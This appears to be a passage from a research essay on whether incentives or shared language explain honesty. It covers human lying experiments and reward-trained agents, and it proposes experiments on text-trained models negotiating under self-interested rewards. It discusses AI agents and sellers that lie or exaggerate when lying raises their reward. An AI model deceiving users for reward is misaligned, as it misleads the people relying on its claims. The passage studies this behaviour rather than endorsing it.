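To make the thesis testable, we can define incentives as what a speaker gets from the listener's act, leaving out any value the speaker puts on truthfulness itself. Researchers also have to establish these payoffs before seeing what the speaker says. The thesis then makes two predictions about people or agents who already share a language:

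- If a change in payoffs makes lying more profitable, speakers become less honest.
- If payoffs stay the same, it makes no difference whether speakers have to say something false to get what they want.

The thesis's claim that language does not explain honesty depends on the second prediction. Existing experiments provide evidence on both predictions, though none was designed to test them. In experiments where people anonymously report a draw or a die roll, I count the payment as the payoff, since they don't have to persuade a listener.

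| Experiment | What changed | Result | Fits the thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and Prorok's team | One member's reward | Its messages misled the team | Yes |
| Charness's players | Payoff for playing A against B rose from 80 to 120 | Pairs in which both played B fell from 88% to 2% | Yes |
| Gneezy's senders | Gain from a successful lie rose from $1 to $10 | Lies rose from 17% to 52% | Yes |
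| Gneezy's senders and direct choosers | Whether taking the extra dollar required a lie | 36% lied, 66% chose it directly | No |
| Abeler and colleagues' reports | Most that people could gain, from a few cents to $50 | Exaggeration hardly changed | No |

In Charness's experiment, most players in the prisoner's dilemma still promised to play B, so the payoffs affected whether they kept the promise more than whether they made it.

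The first prediction fits people's behavior in some settings but not in others, and the second fits it poorly. The evidence is better for a narrower claim: agents that care only about outcomes and keep learning won't keep telling the truth just because they share a code in which they could. This claim would be in doubt if a learner trained only on its own reward kept reporting the exact state long after it had tried exaggerating and found that this increased its reward.

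Amadae's argument about politics points to another test of the second prediction. Amadae tentatively suggests that the strategic view of communication could help people rationalise untruthful behaviour, and that teaching it may challenge the norm of telling the truth. One could give students an anonymous reporting task before and after a course in game theory, with the same payments both times, and compare them with students on another course. If only the game theory students' reports became less honest, something other than the payments would have changed their behaviour.

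### Systems trained on human text

In the negotiation game, only reward shaped how agents used their symbols. The agents had no earlier habits of speech, and no one outside the pair used the same code, so it is unsurprising that incentives explain so much there.

Before a language model is rewarded for sales, it has already learned how people use "waterproof" from a great deal of text. Much of that text comes from writers who were trying to tell readers the truth, and some comes from advertisers and liars. At that stage, the model learns to predict words and gets no extra reward when a reader believes something false. The habits it picks up then, truthful or not, therefore don't come from a sender's bias of the kind Crawford and Sobel studied.

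This means we can't assume the model will behave like an untrained agent given the same reward. But we also can't assume that learning a truthful population's language makes the model truthful. Lewis's convention is a fact about the population, and a single speaker can learn the language perfectly and still lie in it. Yang and colleagues' sellers, for example, invented product features in fluent English.

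The results about what a listener should believe carry over best. If a shopper knows that an assistant would call every coat waterproof, she learns nothing from the claim, whether the assistant learned the word from the internet or through trial and error. These results depend on how the sender's messages vary with the facts, not on where the sender got its vocabulary.

Results about how codes develop are harder to apply to the shopper. Two agents with private symbols can revise their code together, so a symbol that one of them overuses soon means something else to the other. The shopper also hears "waterproof" from friends and reads it on labels, so one exaggerating assistant won't change what the word means to her. She is more like Blumenkamp and Prorok's team before it could retrain. She may learn to distrust the assistant, but until then it can exploit a convention that other speakers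 maintain.

Researchers could separate the effects of language and reward by training the same text-trained models in four groups. Two groups would negotiate in English and two in symbols that initially have no meaning to the models. In each pair, one group would be rewarded for the joint score and the other for each agent's own score. Researchers would then check the English statements against the hidden values and use a probe to measure how much the symbols reveal about those values.

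If the self-interested agents that use English start out truthful but become less so during training, then reward can erode the honesty they learned from text. If they stay truthful after long training in which lying would clearly have earned them more reward, the narrower claim is wrong about them. The runs with symbols would test whether such models can build a new code when their interests conflict, not whether they are honest in an existing one. Training would have to run long enough for the agents to discover that lying earns more reward, since otherwise they might stay truthful only because they had never tried a lie that worked.
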